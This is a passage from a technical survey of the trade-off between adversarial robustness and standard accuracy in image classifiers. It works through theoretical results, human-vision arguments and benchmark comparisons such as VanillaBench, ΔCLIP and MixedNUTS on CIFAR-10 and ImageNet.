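Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, reach the opposite conclusion by assuming that classes overlap. A photograph of an animal from behind might show a cat or a dog, so no classifier can always be right about such an image. The uncertainty also affects nearby images, because their definition of robustness requires correct answers throughout the neighbourhood of an input. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which someone can prove that the label is correct and that no allowed change will alter it. Zhang and Sun calculate that no classifier can exceed 67.49 per cent on this measure for CIFAR-10. The best method they cite had reached 62.84 per cent in 2023.

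Zhang and Sun's figure of 67.49 per cent depends on how they estimated the distribution. They used kernel density estimation, which spreads each known image over the surrounding space and can make separate classes appear to overlap. Their general theorem shows that requiring robustness cannot lower the minimum error, but the error can stay the same, as it does when classes are more than 2ε apart. They therefore prove that overlap lowers the accuracy a robust classifier can reach, but they only estimate how much classes of photographs overlap.

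### People as an existence proof

Many researchers have assumed that accurate and robust image classifiers must exist because people are an example. A person who recognises an elephant in an image still recognises it after an attacker makes small changes to the image. If people are also as accurate as the best networks, no fundamental trade-off prevents a system from being both accurate and robust.

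Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile features that people ignore. Suppose a person labels 95 per cent of a test set correctly with or without an attack, while a network labels 99 per cent correctly without an attack and none with one. Neither does better in both conditions, and the person has the same scores as the classifier in their theorem that uses only the strong feature, so the person is an example of the trade-off. Human vision is a counterexample to the trade-off only on tasks where people match the standard accuracy of the best networks.

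Tsipras and colleagues add that, even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may depend on fragile features and will lose accuracy when robust training removes them. This may well be true, but it is a weaker claim, because the loss would be incidental if a network could reach the same accuracy by learning the features that people use.

How robust people are is also uncertain. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that some adversarial images can mislead people who see them only briefly. It also notes that an image designed to fool many networks at once is more likely to fool another, and that such images sometimes look more meaningful to people. Veerabadran and colleagues likewise found that subtle adversarial changes influence human perception.

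The influence of adversarial images on people's judgements is much weaker than the control they give attackers over networks. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* describes experiments on whether people choose the same labels for these images as networks do. People agreed with the networks to some extent at first, but much of this agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, and from the short list of possible answers. When the researchers controlled for such factors, agreement fell almost to chance.

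*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) defines a stricter test. People would be vulnerable in the same sense as networks if an attacker could take any image, such as a picture of bananas, and make a small change that led people to see any chosen object, such as a crocodile. The paper's "crocodile conjecture" is that no such images exist for people. The paper states that this is not known for certain, but describes such images as extremely unlikely to exist.

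If the conjecture is right, human vision shows that a system can resist these attacks and still recognise most everyday objects. But people learn to see from years of experience, so human vision does not show that a developer can achieve the same with 50,000 small photographs and a particular network.

### Two theoretical results from 2026

Researchers have since studied how large the loss must be when classes do overlap. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, consider two-class problems with any division of the input space between the classes. They prove a limit on how far a division that minimises robust error can be from the one that minimises standard error. As ε shrinks, this distance is at most a constant times ε if the boundary that minimises standard error is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε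 if it has corners.

An example with a single feature x shows why the boundary moves. Suppose that, near zero, the density of the left-hand class is 0.5 − 0.4x and the density of the right-hand class is 0.5 + 0.1x. The ordinary boundary is at zero, where the densities are equal. The robust boundary is at t, where the left-hand density at t − ε equals the right-hand density at t + ε, because these are the farthest points from which the attacker can push an input across the boundary. Solving for t gives t = 0.6ε. If ε is 0.05, the boundary moves by 0.03 and standard accuracy falls by only about 0.02 percentage points.

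The theorem limits how far the boundary can move but not how much accuracy is lost, because that also depends on how many inputs lie near the boundary. In one dimension, a narrow strip around the boundary usually contains few inputs. But in the task with 10,000 weak features, nearly every example lies within 0.06 of the averaging classifier's boundary, so a small movement could affect almost all of them.

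The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, so its bound also holds for more flexible ones. Morris and colleagues, who contrast their own result with earlier work on simple families of classifiers, mistakenly describe it as a theorem about linear classifiers. The two theorems are compatible because they apply under different conditions. The new one assumes that each class has a continuous density, whereas the strong feature in the older task takes only two values. The new theorem also describes what happens as the attack becomes very small, while the older bound applies only when ε is at least 2η.

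Morris and colleagues extend their result to finite samples, but their proof requires a number of examples that grows roughly as ε^(−Cd), where d is the number of features and C is between 1.5 and 3. With ε = 0.1, C = 2 and d = 10, this is about 10²⁰ examples, ignoring constants. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and at the usual ε the number of examples required has more than 9,000 digits. Fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee the result for any real collection of photographs.

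*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves that a loss of accuracy can persist even with unlimited data. It studies linear transformers, which simplify the type of network behind most language models to make proofs easier. The model receives labelled examples of a new task and must label one more input, which an attacker may have altered. In each task, the two classes follow normal distributions with opposite means and the same spread.

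The best rule for such a task is a weighted sum of the features. Without an attack, each feature's weight is its mean divided by its variance, so features with lower variance count for more. Under attack, the best weight is the mean divided by the sum of the variance and τ, which grows with the strength of the attack. Adding τ makes the rule depend less on features whose variance is so low that they would otherwise have very large weights.

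For example, suppose that two features both have a mean of 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with variances of 0.25 and 4. Here the limit on the attacker is the straight-line distance by which the input moves, and a distance of 0.82 makes τ equal to 1. The formula then gives these results:

| Rule | Weights | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an attack | 4 and 0.25 | 98.0% | 67.7% |
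| Best under attack | 0.8 and 0.2 | 96.1% | 71.4% |

If both variances were 1, the weights would change from 1 and 1 to 0.5 and 0.5. Halving both weights leaves every answer the same, so robustness would not reduce accuracy. More generally, Kumano proves that after adversarial training on unlimited tasks and examples, a linear transformer with enough layers loses some standard accuracy whenever the informative features have at least two different variances, and loses none when they all have the same variance. (If the features are correlated, the condition applies to suitable combinations of them.) The theorem does not give the size of the loss.

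A larger or more flexible model would not avoid this loss, because no classifier has a lower robust error than the second rule. The trade-off is therefore fundamental for these distributions. But normal distributions always overlap, so the theorem does not apply to separated classes. The theorem is also consistent with the result of Morris and colleagues, since a loss can exist at every value of ε and still shrink towards zero as the attack weakens.

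Kumano also tested ordinary six-layer transformers, which the theorem does not cover, on pairs of classes from photo datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6 to 52.8 per cent and lowered standard accuracy from 77.4 to 67.0 per cent. On Caltech-256, it raised robust accuracy from 23.8 to 62.4 per cent, while standard accuracy fell from 78.0 to 74.6 per cent, which is within the usual variation between training runs.

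## Adversarial robustness and accuracy: too little data, too small a model or too hard a computation

If the classes of real images are as far apart as Yang and colleagues argued, a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists. Yet adversarial training lowers standard accuracy, and many attacks still succeed. If the cause is too little data, a developer would collect more images; if the network is too small, they would enlarge it; and if the computation is too hard, they would look for a better algorithm.

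### Correct examples that raise the error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, show that limited data can cause a trade-off even when a perfect model exists. Their simplest case is linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose the true weights on two inputs are 1 and 0, so that the correct output always equals the first input. The inputs vary independently around zero, with variances of 1 and 10. A model with weights a and b then has an average squared error of:

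error = 1 × (a − 1)² + 10 × b²

If the training data contain no information about these two inputs, any weights on them fit equally well. The algorithm returns the minimum-norm fit, the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum. This is (0, 0), and its error is 1.

Now the developer adds a correct example with inputs (1, 1) and output 1. Any two weights that sum to 1 fit it, and the minimum-norm choice is (0.5, 0.5). The error rises to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. The first weight is 0.5 closer to the truth and the second is 0.5 further from it, but a mistake of the same size adds ten times as much to the error when it is in the second weight. If the second variance were 2 instead of 10, the error would have fallen to 0.75. A further correct example with inputs (1, 0) would determine both weights and reduce the error to zero.

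The altered images in adversarial training are correctly labeled, like the originals. They force the model to fit details around each training image, and the algorithm's tendency toward small weights then determines the model's answers on other images. This kind of trade-off is incidental because enough data removes it.

Raghunathan and colleagues also analysed an earlier remedy called robust self-training. The developer first trains an ordinary model on the labelled examples and uses it to label a large collection of unlabelled inputs. A second model then trains on both collections to match the labels and keep its answers the same under attack. The extra inputs need no human labelling, but they show how inputs vary. In the example above, they show that mistakes in the second weight add a lot to the error. Among the weights that sum to 1, the method therefore picks those whose predictions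 stay closest to the ordinary model's. These weights are about 0.91 and 0.09, and the error is only 0.09.

For linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled inputs, they prove that this method never has a higher standard error than the ordinary model. Its robust error also equals its standard error, which is the best any model can do. For neural networks they have only experiments. These are their results on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, where the self-training methods used 500,000 extra images without human labels:

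| Training method | Extra images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |

With the extra images, robust self-training beat adversarial training on both robustness and standard accuracy. Robustness still reduced standard accuracy by 4.6 points relative to the matched baseline, ordinary self-training on the same images. Without the extra images, the reduction was 7.9 points.

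With a weaker attack of 2/255 and a smaller network, robust self-training reached a standard accuracy of 95.2 per cent, compared with 94.6 per cent for an ordinary model trained without the extra images. In the first experiment, those images raised the ordinary model's accuracy by 1.2 points, and a similar gain here would put the ordinary model ahead again. Raghunathan and colleagues leave open whether enough unlabelled data could remove the trade-off completely.

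### Why the gap can grow before it shrinks

Raghunathan and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, the smallest containing a fortieth of the images. The gap in standard accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the subsets grew, which suggested to them that it would disappear with unlimited data. This seems to conflict with Tsipras and colleagues' finding that adversarial training helps standard accuracy when there are few training examples and hurts it when there are many.

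*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves that the gap between robustly and ordinarily trained models can grow with more data, or grow and then shrink, depending on the strength of the attack, ε. In one version of the paper's task, a single feature has a mean of 1 for the class labeled 1 and −1 for the class labeled −1, with a standard deviation of 2. Both training methods first multiply each example's feature by its label and average the results, which gives a number near 1 if there are many examples. Ordinary training sets the feature's weight to 1 if this average is positive and to −1 if it is negative. Robust training does the same if the average is farther than ε from zero. Otherwise it sets the weight to 0, because an attacker could cancel the feature.

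A model's score is the average of label times weight times feature, so the best possible score is 1. The gap is the ordinary model's expected score minus the robust model's:

| Training examples | Gap when ε = 0.9 | Gap when ε = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

With one example, ordinary training often gets the sign wrong, so it has little advantage over robust training. With 25, it almost always gets the sign right, but when ε is 0.9, robust training still discards the feature 40 per cent of the time because the sample average falls below 0.9. With 1,000 examples, the average is usually close enough to 1 for robust training to keep the feature. When ε is 1.1, the true mean of 1 is below the threshold, so more data makes robust training more likely to discard the feature.

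More data can also make the robust model itself worse. When ε is 1.1, its score falls from 0.40 with 25 examples to 0.06 with 1,000. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) proves that this can happen under strong attacks, and that extra data may help, then hurt, then help again under attacks of medium strength.

The two experiments may therefore show different parts of the same curve, or the effects of different attacks. Raghunathan and colleagues used weak attacks for their comparison across subsets, which makes a shrinking gap more likely. The early benefit that Tsipras and colleagues found was weaker on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, so the CIFAR-10 results conflict less than the summaries suggest. The theory does not explain this benefit, because the gap in Chen and colleagues' model is never negative, which means adversarial training never improves standard accuracy. An experiment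 on 50,000 images also cannot show whether a shrinking gap would reach zero or level off above it with more data.

### How many examples robustness needs

Limited data can also keep robust accuracy low. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study two classes that follow normal distributions with opposite means in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They choose the spread so that one training example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1 per cent error on unperturbed inputs.

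Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a mean of 1 or −1 and a standard deviation of 5. A classifier trained on one example can use that example's values as its weights. These weights are very noisy, but on an unaltered input the noise mostly cancels out, and the classifier is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.25 can exploit every noisy weight at once, which reduces accuracy to about 47 per cent. Averaging ten training examples removes enough noise that the classifier is almost always right, with or without the attack.

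Averaging about ε²√d examples is generally enough to achieve high robust accuracy in this model, where d is the number of features. Schmidt and colleagues also prove that with fewer than roughly ε²√d / log d examples, any learning algorithm's robust accuracy is close to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Any loss of robustness in this range is unavoidable with that amount of data, but disappears with more.

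Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. An adversarially trained network classified almost all the training images correctly under attack, but only 47 per cent of the test images. Without an attack, it classified about 87 per cent of the test images correctly, so most of the failure to generalise appeared only under attack.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct a task in which robustness requires far more data. Each input consists of a row of coin flips and one extra number. An arbitrary rule assigns a label to every possible row, and the extra number is slightly above or below zero depending on the label. Any learner can use the extra number to classify unaltered inputs perfectly, but an attacker can erase it with a tiny change, so a robust classifier must know the rule. With 22 coin flips there are about 4.2 million possible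 rows, and 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2 per cent of them. The learner can only guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy averages less than 51 per cent.

This seems to contradict *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018), which proves that relatively few examples are enough whenever a robust classifier exists. But the number of examples in that theorem grows with the logarithm of the number of classifiers the learner must consider. For a million classifiers, the base-2 logarithm is only about 20. The 22 coin flips allow 2 to the power of 4.2 million different rules, so the logarithm is 4.2 million. How much data the learner needs therefore depends on how much it can assume in advance, and nobody knows how to count the plausible rules for recognising a cat.

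CIFAR-10 does contain features like the extra number. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving only about 2 per cent of the variation. An ordinary network still classified about 85 per cent of test images correctly from what remained. They also found that doubling the training data added about 5 percentage points of certified robust accuracy, which is much less drastic than the coin-flip task would suggest.

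### Whether the model is too small

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example in which the choice of model causes the whole trade-off. Each feature equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise. The sum of 40,000 features averages 800 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of about 200, so its sign almost always matches the label. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 can shift the sum by 20,000 and reverse its sign.

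Every linear classifier is vulnerable in this task. If one simply adds up some of the features, using more of them improves standard accuracy but gives the attacker more to exploit. A classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 avoids the problem, because a change of 0.5 turns +1 into 0.5, which rounds back to +1. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, rules out any such solution. On MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, Schmidt and colleagues found that similarly setting each pixel to one of two values gave almost the best robustness then known against moderately strong attacks.

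Rounding is a small addition to a model, but Nakkiran also constructs a task in which the robust classifier must be exponentially more complex than the ordinary one. As in the coin-flip task, one fragile feature reveals the label, and the other features determine it through a rule. Here, any program that computes the rule much better than guessing needs exponential time. More examples would not help, because even a developer who knew the rule could not build a practical robust classifier.

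These examples prove that restricting the type of model can cause a trade-off, but not that it does so for photographs. Raghunathan and colleagues object that deep networks are flexible enough to fit even random labels. Prach and Lampert trained networks that fitted the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly with guaranteed robustness, and concluded that model size was not the current bottleneck. They add that larger models would probably help with much larger training sets.

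Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, estimate how large a model must be to fit its training data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. A low L limits what an attacker can achieve with a small change. For n training examples, d input dimensions and p adjustable weights, their law is roughly:

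L ≥ √(nd / p)

A model can usually fit n examples with about n weights, but then L is at least about √d. To bring L down to about 1, the model needs about nd weights, or d times as many.

The proof starts with a single smooth function. In many dimensions, under a condition called isoperimetry, such a function gives nearly the same output for almost all inputs. The probability that it matches the random errors in n labels is therefore only about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p weights can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For one of them to fit the noise, p must be at least about nd/L².

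CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so the law suggests about 154 million weights. This figure is very rough, partly because neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so the images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of slightly more than 10 effective dimensions for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. If CIFAR-10 had 30 effective dimensions, the figure would fall to 1.5 million. The formula also omits constants and measures changes by straight-line distance, whereas the usual attacks on CIFAR-10 limit the change to each value.

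The law applies only if the labels contain noise and the model's training error falls below the noise level. A developer who stops training before that point may not need such a large model. Size is also necessary but not sufficient, so a network with 154 million weights could still be fragile.

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop the assumption about how inputs are distributed. This gives a weaker bound, √(n/p), so about n weights may be enough, or 50,000 for CIFAR-10. They note that a model with about a million weights, far fewer than 154 million, can fit CIFAR-10 robustly. They also prove that L must be at least of the order of n^(1/d) however large the model is, because a huge number of noisy examples in a limited space will lie close together. This bound hardly matters for CIFAR-10, where n^(1/d) is about 1.004.

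Both laws concern the training examples, whereas robust accuracy depends on new ones. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that a sufficiently smooth model that fits noise must do worse under attack on new inputs than on its training inputs. Suppose the noise has a variance of 0.04, the model's squared error on the training data is 0.01, and an attack can change the model's output by at most 0.05. The training error under attack is then at most (0.1 + 0.05)² = 0.0225. On new inputs the error is at least 0.04, because no model can predict the noise.

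More and colleagues recover the same n^(1/d) bound on L when they consider all smooth functions together. Among functions with low error, the bound also depends on the size of the attack. These results link fitting noise to poor robustness on new inputs, but they apply to smooth functions in general and do not involve the number of weights. They therefore give no reason to expect a network of 154 million weights to be robust on new photographs.

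### Whether the computation is too hard

Even with enough data and a large enough model, a learner still has to find the right weights. Bubeck and colleagues construct a task in which finding them is the obstacle. Most directions in the input space contain only normally distributed noise. In a few hidden directions, the two classes cluster around different points, far enough apart for a robust classifier to separate them. Each class still has the same mean and variance as the noise, and many of the same higher-order averages.

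A learner that tried every possible set of hidden directions could find a robust classifier from a number of examples roughly proportional to d. But the number of sets grows exponentially with a power of d, so this search soon becomes impossible. Bubeck and colleagues prove that no statistical-query algorithm, which learns only from averages over the data, each known to limited precision, can do much better. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, belongs to this class. The averages reveal almost nothing about the hidden directions unless the algorithm already has a good estimate of them.

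So far the task is hard even without an attacker. Adding one more feature, which is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other, makes ordinary learning easy, because a simple linear classifier can then label unaltered inputs perfectly. An attacker with ε greater than ρ can erase this difference, so a robust learner still has to search for the hidden directions.

Some classifier for this task is both accurate and robust, so there is no trade-off among all possible classifiers. An efficient statistical-query algorithm can easily find a classifier with high standard accuracy, but it cannot find one with high robust accuracy. A larger network or a better version of gradient descent will not change this. The trade-off is therefore fundamental in practice for statistical-query learners with a realistic limit on computation. A developer who already knew the hidden directions could write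 down the robust classifier immediately.

The theorem does not cover every algorithm. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the result to all efficient algorithms, but for a different task and on the assumption that quadratic residuosity, a problem in number theory, is hard. One class consists of random bits and the other of bits from a generator that only someone with a secret key can tell from random ones. An efficient classifier that has the key can be accurate and withstand changes about as large as the inputs themselves, but an efficient learner without the key cannot do much better than guess under attack.

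Both constructions differ from photographs in that their designers hid the useful pattern on purpose, while people learn to recognise objects without being given a key. If CIFAR-10 were as hard as these tasks, adversarial training would do little better than chance, which is 10 per cent for ten classes. But Raghunathan and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 63.1 per cent with one version of robust self-training. Bubeck and colleagues call a proof for natural distributions the most important open question for their thesis, and a difficult one, because researchers do not agree on what a natural distribution of images is.

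A milder computational obstacle could still exist, and it would be hard to distinguish from a shortage of data. In the hidden-direction task, a large network could memorise its training examples robustly and still fail on new ones, the same pattern that Schmidt and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. This pattern shows that the network has not learned a robust rule that works on new images, but not whether 50,000 images contain too little information to identify such a rule or gradient descent cannot extract it.

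## Adversarial robustness and accuracy: what measurements show

Researchers can measure how much standard accuracy robust classifiers lose without knowing what causes the loss. They seldom do, because papers on robust classifiers usually report standard and robust accuracy but not the standard accuracy of a comparable ordinary classifier. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides this comparison for 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

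Bunzel compared each model with several references. Four come from Papers with Code, a public collection of published results: the best ordinary model, the median one, the median of the top ten, and the best one published by the same year. Another is an ordinary model with the same architecture, or a similar one if nobody had published a score for that architecture. The table gives the average loss of standard accuracy in percentage points. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000 classes.

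| Test | Robust models | Against the best | Against the median | Same or similar architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance of 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

These averages include old and weak models. On ImageNet, the average standard accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.6 per cent in 2019 to 77.4 per cent in 2024, while the best ordinary model improved only from 87.5 to 91.0 per cent.

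### How the baseline changes the loss

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in VanillaBench has a standard accuracy of 93.6 per cent and a robust accuracy of 75.3 per cent. Its standard accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model, 5.3 below the median, and 2.4 below that of WideResNet-28-10, a smaller ordinary network of a related type that scores 96.0 per cent. A company choosing among all available classifiers would give up 5.9 points by picking the robust model, but a researcher measuring the effect of adversarial training itself on accuracy needs a matched baseline.

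VanillaBench only approximates a like-for-like comparison. Of its 184 comparisons by architecture, 94 use a substitute baseline. For example, there is no published score for an ordinary WideResNet-70-16 (the numbers give the network's depth and width), so Bunzel used the 95.34 per cent accuracy of the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. The larger model might well score higher, in which case the true loss is larger. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models were also trained on extra data, while the published baselines generally were not. Raghunathan and colleagues found that such data improves ordinary models too.

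The figure of 17.5 points for CIFAR-100 is probably too high. Bunzel puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model, which has a standard accuracy of 75.13 per cent, 20.21 points below its substitute baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34 per cent, which is exactly WideResNet-40-8's score on CIFAR-10, a much easier test. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 scores 80.75 per cent on CIFAR-100, which would make the loss 5.6 points. The average of 14.0 points for exact matches avoids this problem but covers only ten models.

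According to Bunzel, only two robust models were more accurate than the baseline for their architecture, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on ImageNet. The paper's own figures include a third, which was ahead by 0.17 points on CIFAR-10. Both CIFAR-10 models were compared with substitute baselines, and every model with an exactly matching baseline on that test lost at least 0.84 points. The ImageNet model has an exact match, but Bunzel chose a baseline trained with an older recipe over an improved one. The robust model may have gained from other improvements in training. None of the three results therefore proves that a model can become robust without losing accuracy.

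### Newer records

The newest model in VanillaBench dates from 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, describes a vision transformer (a transformer adapted to images) trained largely on synthetic images. The model reached 95.76 per cent standard accuracy and 74.97 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its standard accuracy is 2.2 points higher than that of the most robust model in VanillaBench, and its robust accuracy is 0.3 points lower.

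Their experiments also show that some of the loss is incidental. Raising β, the weight placed on robustness in training, from 3 to 6 lowered both standard accuracy, from 94.35 to 93.07 per cent, and robust accuracy, from 71.31 to 70.69 per cent. Training the larger version of the network for five times as long raised standard accuracy by 1.0 points and robust accuracy by 2.8 points.

On CIFAR-100, the transformer's standard accuracy was 82.45 per cent, 1.7 points above the ordinary WideResNet-28-10. This does not mean that robustness improved accuracy, because the transformer also had a different architecture, more data and much longer training. Its robust accuracy was only 44.07 per cent.

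### ΔCLIP and the claim of almost no cost

The strongest claim that robustness costs almost nothing comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*. They worked with CLIP, a kind of model that learns to match images with captions from the web. It can classify photographs without special training by choosing the description that fits best. Earlier researchers had made OpenAI's CLIP more robust by briefly fine-tuning it on ImageNet, as in a model called FARE. Wang and colleagues instead used adversarial training from the start of pre-training, and called the result ΔCLIP. These are the models' accuracies in per cent, with an attack of 4/255:

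| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet under attack | ImageNet-A | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP (ordinary) | 76.6 | 0 | 77.5 | 61.4 |
| OpenCLIP (ordinary) | 72.8 | not given | 46.5 | 62.3 |
| FARE (robust) | 70.8 | 35.4 | 23.7 | 18.2 |
| ΔCLIP (robust) | 74.8 | 60.0 | 46.1 | 37.8 |

On ImageNet, ΔCLIP is only 1.8 points less accurate than OpenAI's model and far more robust. But ΔCLIP is a larger network trained on a different, larger collection of images. Half of its captions were synthetic, and it was also trained to generate captions. OpenAI's model is therefore not a matched baseline, and making a model robust may reduce its accuracy by more than 1.8 points.

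ImageNet-A consists of photographs that were difficult for earlier classifiers. ΔCLIP scores 31.4 points below OpenAI's model on it, but almost the same as OpenCLIP, which has had no adversarial training. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's private training data tends to help on this test, so the data, rather than adversarial training, may explain most of the difference. The result on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, is harder to attribute to data. OpenAI's model and OpenCLIP both score about 62 per cent although they were trained on different data, while ΔCLIP scores 37.8.

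A matched comparison would need an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same images and captions with the same additional task. Its training would also need the same three stages. ΔCLIP trained on 5.12 billion small images, then 512 million medium ones and 128 million larger ones. Researchers would still have to choose between matching the data and matching the computation, because the two-step search for each adversarial change in the first stage roughly triples the computation per image. With the same computing budget, an ordinary model could therefore train on about three times as many images.

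Wang and colleagues made a closer comparison in the same paper. They connected ΔCLIP to a language model to answer questions about photographs, and trained one version in the ordinary way and another adversarially with ε = 8/255. On a standard set of questions, the second stage of adversarial training raised accuracy under an attack of that size from 41.1 to 52.4 per cent, but lowered standard accuracy from 74.8 to 69.5 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because the adversarial version also adjusted the image network and used a less compute-intensive method to update the language model. Still, it suggests that increasing robustness reduced standard accuracy even for a model that started from ΔCLIP.

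### Where the loss arises and how to reduce it

FARE started from the weights of OpenAI's CLIP, so comparing the two shows fairly directly what adversarial fine-tuning does. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, found that this fine-tuning lowered average standard accuracy on 16 datasets from 69.8 to 56.2 per cent. To find where the loss arose, they replaced CLIP's parts with FARE's one after another, starting from the input.

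On one collection of everyday objects, replacing only the first layer raised robust accuracy from 0 to 55.0 per cent. Replacing the next component as well raised it to 80.7 per cent, and replacing later layers added little. The new first layer weakened fine detail, which contains much of an adversarial change. The next component had become largely insensitive to the image. Its average output for 500 random photographs was almost the same as its output for a blank white picture.

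On ImageNet, which FARE had used for fine-tuning, these early replacements improved robustness but reduced standard accuracy. On photographs of flowers, which it had not used, robustness and accuracy both fell as more layers were replaced, so the changes to the deeper layers brought no benefit there. Nie and colleagues attribute this loss to overfitting, meaning the network had adapted too closely to its fine-tuning data.

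They then kept all of CLIP's original weights and added only a slight blur to the input and a fixed pattern in the first block of the network, which they tuned on 2,000 images. Average standard accuracy was 67.0 per cent, so the loss shrank from 13.6 to 2.8 points. Accuracy still fell from 90.8 to 81.5 per cent on photographs of food, but only from 88.1 to 87.3 per cent on the everyday objects.

The robustness of this method is less certain than its standard accuracy. Nie and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 57.2 per cent under one of AutoAttack's methods, but 53.5 per cent under an older and usually weaker attack of the same size. Robust accuracy depends on the worst allowed change, so the true figure is at most 53.5 per cent. The lower of FARE's scores on the same two attacks was 52.8 per cent. The method clearly recovers standard accuracy, but its advantage over FARE in robustness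 may be very small.

Adversarial training can also alter some images more than is useful. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images that a network labelled correctly but could be made to mislabel with a tenth of the usual ε. Using smaller changes to these images during training hardly affected the network's robustness, and a suitable reduction improved its standard accuracy. Using smaller changes to the other images greatly reduced robustness. The researchers suggest that full-strength changes to images near a decision boundary complicate the boundary without helping the network on new images.

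Another approach combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one without changing either. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) takes a weighted average of the probabilities that the two classifiers give to each class. This can work because robust classifiers tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack.

Suppose the robust classifier has a weight of 0.6 and the ordinary one 0.4, and the ordinary one always assigns its predicted class a probability of 1. On an unaltered photograph of a cat, the ordinary classifier predicts "cat", while the robust one wrongly assigns 0.5 to "dog" and 0.3 to "cat". The combined scores are 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58 for "cat" and 0.30 for "dog", so the combined prediction is correct. Suppose an attacker then alters a photograph of a dog so that the ordinary classifier predicts "cat". If the robust classifier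 assigns 0.9 to "dog" and 0.05 to "cat", the combined scores are 0.54 for "dog" and 0.43 for "cat", and the combined prediction is still correct. The robust classifier needs a weight above one half, because otherwise it could never outweigh the ordinary one.

MixedNUTS also uses three parameters to adjust the robust classifier's outputs, widening the gap between its confident and unconfident answers. On CIFAR-100, its standard accuracy was 7.86 points higher than that of the best single robust model, and its robust accuracy was 0.87 points lower. On CIFAR-10, the combination reached 95.19 per cent standard accuracy, and 69.71 per cent robust accuracy under attacks that Bai and colleagues designed specifically against it. The newer vision transformer does better on both measures.

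The combination requires running two networks and doesn't remove the trade-off entirely, but it shows that much of the accuracy loss in a single robust model is avoidable on these datasets. No combination could avoid the trade-off in the task that Tsipras and colleagues invented, because their theorem covers every classifier.

### A predicted ceiling near 90 per cent

Even the best models in these studies mislabel about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under attack. In 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to estimate how far larger models and more data could reduce this error. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss (a measure of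 its error) from its size and data. With images of perfect quality, one version of the law is:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

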